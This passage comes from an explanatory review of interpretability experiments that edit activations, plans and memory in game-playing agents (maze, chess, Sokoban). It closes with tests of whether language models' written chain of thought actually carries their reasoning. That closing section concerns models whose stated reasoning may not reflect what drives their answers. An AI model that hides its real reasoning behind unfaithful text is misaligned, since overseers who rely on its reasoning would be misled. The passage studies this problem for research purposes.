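| 11 other channels | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Moving the cheese increases the change only for the cheese-tracking channels, as the claim predicts. Even for these channels, about 70% of the change occurs when the cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of cheese location is weaker than they would expect if the claim were entirely accurate.

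The test may understate the effect, for two reasons. It averages over every open square, including corridors where the agent has only one sensible move. The researchers also seem to have used a different maze for each channel, so the 11 channels in the last column may have indicated 11 different places.

### Steering the agent with one activation

If the rest of the network uses high activations in these channels to locate the cheese, an experimenter should be able to create a false cheese location by editing an activation. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at every step. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit didn't always attract the agent, just as real cheese doesn't, and it worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner.

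To measure this, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each open square in turn, and calculated how likely the agent was to take the direct route there. A long route is less likely than a short one even if every step is fairly likely, so they used the geometric mean of the step probabilities:

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the correct action at step i, and t is the number of steps. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647. Editing one activation in each of the 11 channels, using a smaller value of +1.0, gave 0.695. This gain compounds over a route. If every step on a ten-step route had these probabilities, the chance of following the whole route would rise from 1.3% to 2.6%.

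Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The researchers conclude that other parts of the network also encode the cheese's location. This is likely, because networks are often redundant, but the edit is also crude, which may explain part of the gap. It changes one number, while real cheese produces a whole pattern of activations in each channel. Patching in the complete pattern from a maze with real cheese on the target square would separate the two explanations.

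Mini and colleagues also built a steering vector from all 128 channels. They recorded the activations with the agent at its starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without it, and took the difference. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes.

This result is guaranteed at the starting square because the rest of the network depends only on this layer, so subtracting the vector there produces exactly the same output as removing the cheese. The same vector also kept working after the agent had moved, and it seemed to work in other mazes if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. These findings are more informative, and they suggest that the vector represents the location of the cheese rather than the layout of one maze.

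Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more often. A second vector, made by comparing mazes with and without a path to the extreme top right, had the opposite pattern. Adding it drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it had no clear effect. An experimenter who only added the vectors, or only subtracted them, could have concluded that one of them did nothing.

### Future moves in a chess network

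The maze channels represent something in the network's current input. A chess network may also need to represent future events, such as the move it will make after the opponent replies. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such representations in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero.

The researchers studied Leela's network without its usual search, so it chose each move in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could edit one square's activations at a time.

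The network was trained with supervised learning to predict which moves an earlier version of Leela favoured when it played games using search. Its training data therefore came from a reinforcement learning system, but its own training was a form of imitation, and it did not learn directly from winning and losing. Jenner and colleagues also trained it further so that it no longer needed the previous positions in the game.

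The researchers used chess puzzles with one winning move. They discarded any that a much smaller network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for those, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third move because the researchers count each player's turn separately.

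For each puzzle, they made a corrupted version by adding, removing or moving one piece. They chose changes that made Leela stop choosing the winning move but barely affected the smaller network. They then patched the activations of one square in one layer from the corrupted version into a run on the original puzzle, a method called noising.

They measured the result in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gives to the winning move. The changed square mattered most in early layers, and the destination of the first move, from which the network calculates its output, mattered most in late layers. In the middle layers, the destination of the third move became important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the remaining squares averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

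The information about the third move then has to reach the square of the first move. An attention head in layer 12 (L12H12) often carries it there. The head has 4,096 numbers, one for each pair of squares, that determine how much information passes between them. Setting the number for this pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero had much less effect.

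Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When a rook made the third move, for example, the researchers blocked the information that "rook heads" carried from the destination square of that move. Blocking the heads that matched the piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking heads for other pieces, or information from a random square, had little effect. A probe also predicted the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

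These results are good evidence that Leela's choice depends on information about a later move, at least in these puzzles. However, in 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. The effects are generally much weaker in the remaining puzzles, where zeroing the number in L12H12 that links the first and third moves has less effect than zeroing the other 4,095.

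### Longer sequences and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the player's next two moves, the fifth and the seventh. The fifth move's destination affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. The effect was strong when the opponent's fourth move landed on the same square as the player's third, and weak when the fifth move landed on the same square as the fourth. The same pattern held for the third move. The seventh move seemed close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead, since probes could predict it only slightly better than in an untrained network.

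Jenner and colleagues had examined only one sequence of moves per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz selected 609 positions in which Leela gave each of two moves a probability of about one half. Corrupting the destination of one first move made Leela favour the other move. Corrupting the third move of one sequence often had the same effect, as one would expect if the network compares where the two sequences lead.

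Cruz says these experiments can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. The network may, for example, have learned to recognise an arrangement of pieces as a sacrifice followed by checkmate, without working through the moves. The intervention results would look similar if that pattern were stored on the square where the checkmate takes place.

### A solution the network finds but doesn't play

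Information can affect a network's output without determining its choice. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) took Leela's activations after each layer and passed them directly to the part of the network that selects a move. This indicates which move Leela would choose if it stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, Leela would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer, but its final choice was a different move. They call these forgotten puzzles and found 8,648 of them using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues.

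Repeating the earlier tests on these puzzles gave similar results, though the edits had somewhat smaller effects. In one puzzle, zeroing the number in L12H12 that links the first and third moves reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Measured by log odds, the information about the third move mattered a great deal, but Leela would have played the wrong move with or without the edit. A study that reports only changes in log odds can therefore overstate how much a variable affects what an agent does.

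Most forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice, and Leela usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they calculated the direction in layer 13 that most increases Leela's preference for moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way. They chose the strength of the push on half of 10,000 puzzles and tested it on the other half, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Over all 10,000, at the best strength, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. At that strength, it also solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the strength.

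Random directions did much worse under the same procedure, so the improvement did not come merely from disturbing the network. But the researchers need more support for their conclusion that a preference for safety overrides solutions Leela has already found. With the same push, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the main set that no layer had solved before, so the push does more than restore overridden solutions. The winning move in these puzzles is often a sacrifice, and almost any push towards attacking play would help Leela find it. Testing the push on puzzles with a quiet winning move would show how much of the gain comes from a general shift towards attack.

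### Activations the network never produces

An edit can put a network into a state that no real input would cause, and the network's behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that such states are hard to avoid even when every inserted value comes from a real run.

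Suppose a layer has two activations, and real inputs always produce points within a circle of radius 1 around zero. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first activation from the first input into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough patches of this kind, the same happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the activation axes. They also measured the effects of three common methods of editing language models, and each produced activations that differed from natural ones.

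An unnatural edit may be harmless. Suppose the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the input is h + v, where v is the unnatural part of the edit. If Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so v doesn't affect the rest of the network. An edit is misleading if it activates a route through the network that ordinary inputs never use, especially when the result matches the researcher's prediction. It may also change behaviour in situations that the researcher didn't test. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an edit is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

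This objection can also be raised against the maze edits, because after patching, 11 channels hold activations from one maze and the other 117 hold activations from another. Patching from a maze with the cheese in the same place is a good control, because it creates a similar mixture without moving the cheese, and it changed the action much less often. The single edit of +5.5 has no such control. The researchers tuned that value by hand on one maze, so it would be useful to check whether real cheese ever produces an activation that high in channel 55.

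Jenner and colleagues reduced the problem by changing only one chess piece, which keeps the two runs similar. Their edits to attention head L12H12 set numbers to zero, which may be less natural, but zeroing thousands of other numbers in the same head did less damage. Sandmann and colleagues' random directions are a similar control. These controls show that the network doesn't fail merely because it was disturbed, but they don't show that the effective edit works through the network's normal computation. The best way to test that is to compare the edit with a real change to the input, such as moving the cheese. If the agent takes the same actions after both, in many different mazes, the edit is less likely to be working through an abnormal computation.

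Researchers can also try to keep the edits close to natural activations. Some methods learn which directions to patch, and Grant and colleagues add a penalty during this learning when the edited activations stray too far from natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion weights, the penalty made the edits more natural without making them less accurate. Grant and colleagues present it as a first step toward a solution.

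### Directions that act through a different route

Patching a single direction, rather than whole channels or squares, can mislead researchers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can have exactly the predicted effect even though the network doesn't use that direction to carry the information.

Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three internal activations, which are h = (x, 0, x) for every input, and its output is

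y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The first activation varies with x but does not affect the output. The second could change the output but is always 0. Only the third carries information about x to the output. Suppose a researcher patches along the direction halfway between the first two, (1, 1, 0) / √2, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

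The difference between the two runs came from the first activation, and the patch moved half of that difference into the second, which is normally inactive. The third activation, which does carry x, stayed at 1, so this result only appears to prove that the direction carries x.

Such directions can easily exist in real networks. In GPT-2 small, each processing block ends by compressing 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues call the part of a direction that lies in these dimensions disconnected. As a control, they remove the disconnected part and patch again. If the effect largely disappears, the direction probably worked because of a difference that the network normally ignores.

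They tried this on the task of naming the right one of two people, using sentences that differed only in which name came first. An automatic search found the direction whose patching best made GPT-2 act as if the names had changed places. In the table, a reduction of 100% means that the model no longer prefers the right name on average, and a higher figure means that it prefers the wrong one:

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference for the right name (%) | Answers that changed to the wrong name (%) |
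|---|---|---|
| Whole processing block in layer 8 | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction found in that block | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The direction in the processing block loses most of its effect, while the one in the residual stream keeps nearly all of it. The first row also shows that patching the whole block doesn't push the model towards the wrong name at all, so it is suspicious that patching one direction inside it does. Two parts of the block could carry the information and cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that this happens in so many blocks.

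Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the control can also reject a direction that carries the information. In the small network, the third activation corresponds to the direction (0, 0, 1), and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction seems to fail the test.

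That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line it spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5. But the same calculation gives 5 for the misleading direction, because this network has only one output and so only one connected direction. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the control can't distinguish the two directions in this example. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the connected part has 768 dimensions.

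Wu and colleagues also argue that the search in the processing block found nothing worth explaining, since patching changed only 4.2% of answers, compared with around 85% in their own work on another language model. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They say that several components often share a task, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Both arguments have merit, but a researcher who required a high rate of changed answers would have rejected the misleading direction here without any further control.

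This problem is less likely to affect the maze and chess patches, because the researchers replaced whole channels or all the activations for a square rather than searching for a direction that produced the desired behaviour. It is more likely to affect Sandmann and colleagues' direction, which they calculated from its effect on Leela's output. Moving the activations along this direction changes how Leela plays, but that does not show that Leela's own late layers use it to favour safe moves. Researchers could test this by removing the disconnected part of the direction, then patching along the rest using activations from positions where Leela plays safely and positions where it attacks.

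## Editing plans and memory in recurrent agents

The maze and chess networks compute each action from the current input alone. A recurrent agent also has a hidden state, a set of activations that it carries from one step to the next. This is the memory state mₜ of the perception-action loop. Editing it can change what the agent does many steps later, even if the edit does not change the environment.

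Researchers have edited agents' hidden states to test whether an agent follows a plan stored there and whether it relies on its memory of a maze.

### Sokoban and the DRC agent

The player in Sokoban can push a box but can't pull it, so a box in a corner stays there. One careless push can make a level unsolvable long before it ends. A player who considers only the next move will often fail, which is why researchers use the game to study planning.

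Most of this research concerns the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory forms a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer. The usual version has three layers and runs all of them three times before each action, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run is called a "tick".

The DRC is model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. It still behaves as if it plans. For example, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that its solve rate rises by 4.7% if it sees the first board ten times before it has to move. But extra computation could also help an agent that relies on complicated rules of thumb instead of planning.

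*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues, looks for planning inside an agent's network. The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained their agent for 250 million steps on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes and four targets.

### Two concepts for each square

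The researchers guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, and defined two concepts:

- Agent approach direction: whether the agent will step onto this square again during the episode and, if so, from which direction it will do so next.
- Box push direction: whether the agent will push a box off this square again and, if so, in which direction the next box will go.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The values depend on the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers could label a board only after the episode had ended.

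They then trained linear probes on the memory of each layer. The smallest probe used only the 32 numbers for the square in question, and a larger one used the surrounding 3 × 3 block. Baseline probes received the same squares of the board itself instead of the agent's memory. Most squares have the value "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting it. The researchers therefore calculated an F1 score for each of the five values and averaged them. The table gives these averages, worked out from the published scores for each value, with a maximum of 100:

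| Concept and size of probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Board alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, one square | 80.2 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 22.6 |
| Agent approach, 3 × 3 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 46.2 |
| Box push, one square | 86.8 | 93.5 | 87.4 | 25.4 |
| Box push, 3 × 3 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 52.3 |

The one-square baseline is a weak comparison because it receives only the contents of a single square and predicts "never" almost every time. The 3 × 3 baseline does about twice as well but still falls far short of the probes that read the agent's memory. A linear probe can't trace a route around walls, so the agent's network must have computed most of the route before the probe read the result. Enlarging the probe helps much less when it reads the agent's memory, which suggests that the agent stores most of its information about a square at that square's own position. The researchers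 used this result to decide where to make their edits.

### Plans that change before the agent moves

Drawing the probes' predictions as arrows on the board usually produces connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. In some levels, the first route ran through a corridor that the agent couldn't use, and a longer route replaced it a few ticks later. In others, two boxes had routes to the same target until one box's route switched to another target.

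The researchers selected these examples, mostly from levels they had designed, so the examples don't show how often the agent revises a bad plan. Some also suggest that the agent doesn't search thoroughly. When the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent's plan changed to use that route in three of the five examples they present and stayed the same in the other two.

To measure the effect of extra computation, they also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose over those ticks. The scores measure how well the plan matches what the agent later does, which they interpret as the quality of the plan. But an agent that settled firmly on a bad plan would also score well.

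Another experiment gives better evidence that the extra ticks improve the plan. The agent started beside a box at the entrance to a corridor, next to a target. Pushing the box straight onto that target would block the corridor and cut off another box and target at the far end. With corridors of length 2, 6, 10 and 14, the agent needed to wait 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps, respectively, to solve at least half the levels. A search that worked backward from the far end would need more time in a longer corridor, and the routes that the probes read from the agent's memory did grow backward from that end.

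### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers edited them. A probe has a vector of 32 weights for each value of a concept. If g is the agent's memory at a square and w is the probe's vector for a chosen value, the edit is

g′ = g + w

They used two sets of 200 levels. Each set consisted of 25 designs in eight orientations:

- In the path levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path.
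- In the box levels, three boxes stood next to targets, and the agent could push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route.

Without edits, the agent took the short route. At every step, the researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route, until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

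As a control, they repeated the edits with vectors from five untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives the average success rate and the standard deviation across five probes:

| Edit | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) | Layer 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path, trained probes | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 0.0 |
| Path, random vectors | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
| Box, trained probes | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
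| Box, random vectors | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors worked far better on average, but the control is less reassuring than its averages suggest. For path edits in layer 3, the five random probes had an average success rate of 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, so their results must have varied widely. Because success rates can't be negative, the average of their squares can't exceed the highest rate times the average rate. At least one random probe must therefore have steered the agent in at least 69% of the levels, while the other four averaged less than 18%.

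A random vector can succeed because the path levels offer only two options. Any edit that makes the agent treat the squares of the short path as unusable may send it down the long one, whether or not the vector represents "never" in the network. The location of the edit may therefore explain part of the success. Five random probes are too few to estimate how often random vectors succeed. Testing a few hundred would show whether the trained vectors are exceptional or just better than most, and adding the trained vectors to irrelevant squares would show how much the location matters.

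The box edits in layer 3 are more convincing, with a success rate of 80.6%, compared with 4.1% for random vectors. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors and added only the direction, success fell in both sets of levels, but much more in the path levels. They suggest that the agent chooses its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never", and depends less on these marks when choosing a route for a box. This would explain why a crude disturbance to the short path can be enough to change the agent's path.

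The researchers also tried to improve the agent's play with edits. They built 200 blocked-corridor levels that the agent could not solve without waiting. Adding a direction vector at the entrance to the corridor, or at the box beside it, made the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. An edit that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to do this. In layer 2, editing the agent's planned path worked well, but editing the box's planned direction worked no better than adding random vectors. In layer 3, the box edit was the more effective of the two.

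These experiments show that changing the plan can change the agent's behaviour, but not that the board affects its moves only through the plan. The agent might also have quick reactions that usually agree with the plan, and a strong edit to the plan could override them. To find out how much the agent normally depends on the plan, researchers have to remove it and see what the agent can still do.

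### When plans appear in training

If the agent uses these plans, it should start to benefit from waiting at about the same point in training as the plans appear. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million training steps for the first 50 million. They trained new probes for each copy, since the concepts depend on how that copy behaves. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each copy could solve only if it first waited for five steps.

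Copies with more readable plans gained more from waiting, and the correlation was strong in all three layers. Copies whose plans improved more over the 15 extra ticks also gained more. This second finding bears more directly on the proposed explanation because it concerns what happens during the wait.

Comparing saved copies cannot rule out that the two abilities emerged together without one depending on the other, and all the copies come from a single training run. Steering each copy would be a stronger test because it would show whether the plans begin to affect behaviour at the point in training when waiting begins to help.

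In the study's appendices, the researchers also report evidence of planning in DRC agents with different numbers of layers and ticks, and in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet, a type of feedforward network. They found signs of planning in preliminary probing of a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan, too. They say it remains unknown whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Sokoban is unusually well suited to the kind of search they describe because the boxes and targets are obvious starting points.

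### Channels that store the route

Taufeeque and colleagues examined another DRC network, trained on 10 × 10 boards, and found that they could read its plans without probes. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel contains one number per square. In many channels, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will later move in a particular direction. One channel might represent "right" and another "down".

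The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as path channels, which represent the future movements of boxes, the agent or both. The other 37 either represent other information, such as the next action and the locations of targets, or have no clear meaning. Short-term path channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term ones predict later moves. The network uses both kinds when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second box's direction until the first box has passed, and then a short-term channel stores it.

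The researchers next removed the information these channels carry from step to step. They set a channel's stored value to zero and let the network recompute it from a single observation. The channel could still respond to the board but could no longer preserve a plan.

| Channels that lost their stored values | Fall in solve rate (%) |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6 ± 2.8 |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3 ± 2.4 |
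| The 37 other channels | 10.5 ± 1.9 |

Removing the path channels tests whether the agent can manage without the stored plan, which provides much of the evidence missing from the steering experiments. It did about four times as much damage as removing the same number of other channels. But the agent still solved some levels with no stored path information. It may have rebuilt a short plan from each new observation or solved easy levels by other means, and the solve rate alone doesn't distinguish these explanations.

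The researchers also traced how the network builds its plans by examining the weights that connect the channels. If the "right" channel is active on a square with a box, one set of weights also activates that channel one square to the right, where the push would move the box. Repeating this extends the route forward. Other weights extend routes backward from the targets, and weaker ones allow routes to turn. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

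Several edits to the weights support this account. In a level with two equally good routes, the researchers cut the connections that let the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other, and both routes then stayed active. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level, 16 times the area of its training boards. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because damage to the network would be unlikely to improve it this way. The researchers analyzed one network in detail, but they found similar channels and connections in four others.

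Under this mechanism, short routes usually win because their two halves meet sooner and then suppress the alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues found that longer routes were not penalized with lower activations, even though the agent loses 0.1 points with every step. They used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. In ordinary levels, the route that connects first is usually also the one that loses the fewest points, so one could not tell from the agent's score which of these properties it relies on.

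Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. There is good evidence that it builds and discards routes. Their suggestion that the path activations also act as estimates of value is more speculative, and they list several ways the activations differ from ordinary estimates of future reward.

### How far the two studies disagree

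Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that earlier probes found "a predictive, not causal representation". In their view, the probes gave weight to path channels but also to channels that merely happened to be correlated with the plan. To compare the two approaches, they took 10,000 steps from ordinary games and tried to make the agent choose a different action:

| What the researchers edited | Success (%) |
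|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next action to the output | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Directions from box-movement probes | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Directions from agent-movement probes | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

The first row is weak evidence about planning, because overwriting the next action just before the output is almost the same as choosing it. For box movements, editing the channels beat editing the probe directions by only 3.8 points, which is little more than the uncertainty. Editing the probe directions still worked more than 80% of the time, so it's hard to call them "not causal". The criticism is much stronger for agent movements, where editing the channels worked more than twice as often.

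The low scores for agent movements seem to conflict with the results of Bush and colleagues, whose path edits worked at least 90% of the time. The choice of situations could explain much of the difference. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but their test included steps on which it was. In Bush and colleagues' path levels, the agent had to walk to the boxes before it could push any. The edits also differed, since Bush and colleagues repeatedly marked a whole path as unusable, while Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change a single action.

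The studies agree that the network stores future moves square by square, builds routes from both ends, and acts on them. They disagree mainly about whether a probe's direction cleanly measures the plan. Path channels are a cleaner measure than probes in the network where researchers found them. Probes are still useful when no single channel has an obvious meaning.

### Transplanting the memory of a maze

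A hidden state can contain memories as well as plans, and an agent may need to remember what it has discovered about its surroundings. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this with an agent that sees only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it in a 10 × 10 maze.

The agent attempts the same maze repeatedly. After it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state. It has to explore at first, but later goes straight to the goal. Unlike the memoryless agent in the corridor, it can't use its position to record the route, because every attempt begins at the same square. The researchers trained this agent with evolution strategies, a method that makes many slightly altered copies of a network and favours changes that improve the score.

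Once the agent has settled on a route, its hidden state goes through nearly the same sequence of values on every attempt. Agents that started a new run with a hidden state copied from this stage most often took about 50 steps to settle on the best route, compared with about 250 for agents that started with an empty memory.

This shows that the hidden state contains what the agent needs to find its way. That result is almost inevitable, because the weights don't change between attempts and the agent's position resets, so only the hidden state can carry what the agent has learned. Testing which part of the hidden state matters would be more informative.

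To answer it, Li and colleagues described each route as a map, with high values on the route that fade with distance from it. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of activations that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations of values on the map. If A is the matrix that converts a hidden state h into these combinations, the edit has three steps:

1. Calculate z = A·h for the settled hidden state.
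2. Replace some of the numbers in z with random noise.
3. Convert the result back into a hidden state and insert it at the start of a run.

| Hidden state at the start | Most common time to settle (steps) |
|---|---|
| Empty | About 250 |
| Complete transplant | About 50 |
| Only the most correlated combinations kept | About 50 |
| Only the most correlated combinations randomised | About 250 |

Scrambling the less correlated combinations, in the second-to-last row, did no visible harm, so the loss in the last row can't be a general effect of adding noise. The correlations suggested which combinations to test, and the edits confirmed that the agent depends on the more correlated ones.

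Li and colleagues conclude that these combinations contain almost all the information the agent needs for navigation. That is harder to assess because they don't say how many combinations they kept when they describe the experiment. The times are also the peaks of histograms, so they could hide a minority of runs in which the transplant failed. The researchers found similar correlations in agents with other networks, tasks and training methods, but they tested the transplant only in this agent.

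Transplanting memory between mazes would be a more specific test. If an agent in one maze received a memory formed in another and set off along the other maze's route, the experimenter would know that the memory encodes a particular route. A faster start in the original maze would not show this, because the agent would also be expected to start faster if the memory contained a map from which it worked out its route each time.

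### Edits that fade

The same study helps explain why the timing of an edit matters. Li and colleagues ran pairs of agents that were identical except for a tiny disturbance, and measured the distance δ between them at each step. They then averaged the logarithm of its growth:

λ = average of log(δₜ₊₁ / δₜ)

If λ is negative, the disturbance shrinks. At λ = −0.01, about 37% of it would remain after 100 steps. λ was mostly negative in trained agents and positive in untrained networks. When the researchers disturbed the hidden state of a settled agent, the state usually returned to its normal cycle soon afterwards.

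A single small edit to such an agent's memory may therefore fade even if the agent uses that memory, which is another reason to repeat edits, as Bush and colleagues did. But in Bossfight and Bigfish, two games with many moving objects, the hidden state sometimes took much longer to settle after a disturbance.

A large edit may not fade, even if the agent keeps receiving the same observations, because it could leave the agent in a different stable state. Li and colleagues started a network from each of 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed it the observations from a successful route. Many runs settled into stable cycles, but most of these cycles produced the wrong actions, so the observations alone were not enough to restore the right memory.

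## Testing mediators in language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model that reasons before it answers writes some of its intermediate results as text, often called a chain of thought, and reads them back while writing the answer. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The chain of thought is a convenient mediator to study because anyone can read and edit it, but the model's answer doesn't have to depend on it.

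### Two routes from the prompt to the answer

A prompt can affect the answer through the written reasoning. It can also affect the answer directly, because the model can still process the prompt in its activations when it answers.

Suppose a researcher adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A professor thinks the answer is B". The researcher collects the model's reasoning with and without the hint, pairs each version of the reasoning with each version of the question, and records the probability that the model answers B. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

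| Probability of answering B | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Question with the hint | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The total effect of the hint is 0.90. Inserting the hinted run's reasoning into the original run raises the probability by 0.20, which is the pure indirect effect (PIE). Restoring the original reasoning in the hinted run lowers the probability by 0.65, which is the natural indirect effect (NIE). The pure direct effect is 0.25, and the interaction is 0.45. A researcher could therefore attribute 22% of the total effect to the reasoning using the PIE, or 72% using the NIE.

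Many simpler experiments leave the prompt unchanged and delete, alter or resample the reasoning text. They test whether the answer depends on that text, but not which facts from the prompt it carries to the answer.

### Deleting and altering the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, carried out an early set of these experiments. Their main model had 175 billion weights, and its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward reflects which answers people prefer. They used four tests:

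- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake, then let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with dots, to find out whether the model benefits just from having more text to process.
- They had a language model reword the beginning of the reasoning, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information.

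The table gives results for four of their eight tasks. The first two columns of numbers are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the text:

| Task | Changed after cutting | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
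| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| Easy science questions (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model relied on its reasoning far more for algebra than for easy science questions. On the logic questions, reasoning affected the answers without improving them. Dots didn't improve accuracy on any task, and rewording the reasoning made little difference.

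An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning, because the model may also be able to work out the answer from the question alone. This is likely for the easy science questions, since the model got 96% of them right without reasoning.

On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights more often changed its answer after reasoning than the one with 175 billion did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely less on written reasoning when a task is easy for them. Their models typically wrote about four sentences of reasoning, so this trend may not apply to current reasoning models, which can write more than a hundred.

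*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets a stricter standard for claiming that the text carries the reasoning. Under this standard, changing a relevant step should systematically change the answer, and extra text without the relevant content should not have the same benefit. The model's commitment to an answer should also develop along with the text, rather than appear earlier in its activations. Lanham and colleagues' tests address the first two requirements, but the third requires examining the model's activations.

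### Hints that the model doesn't mention
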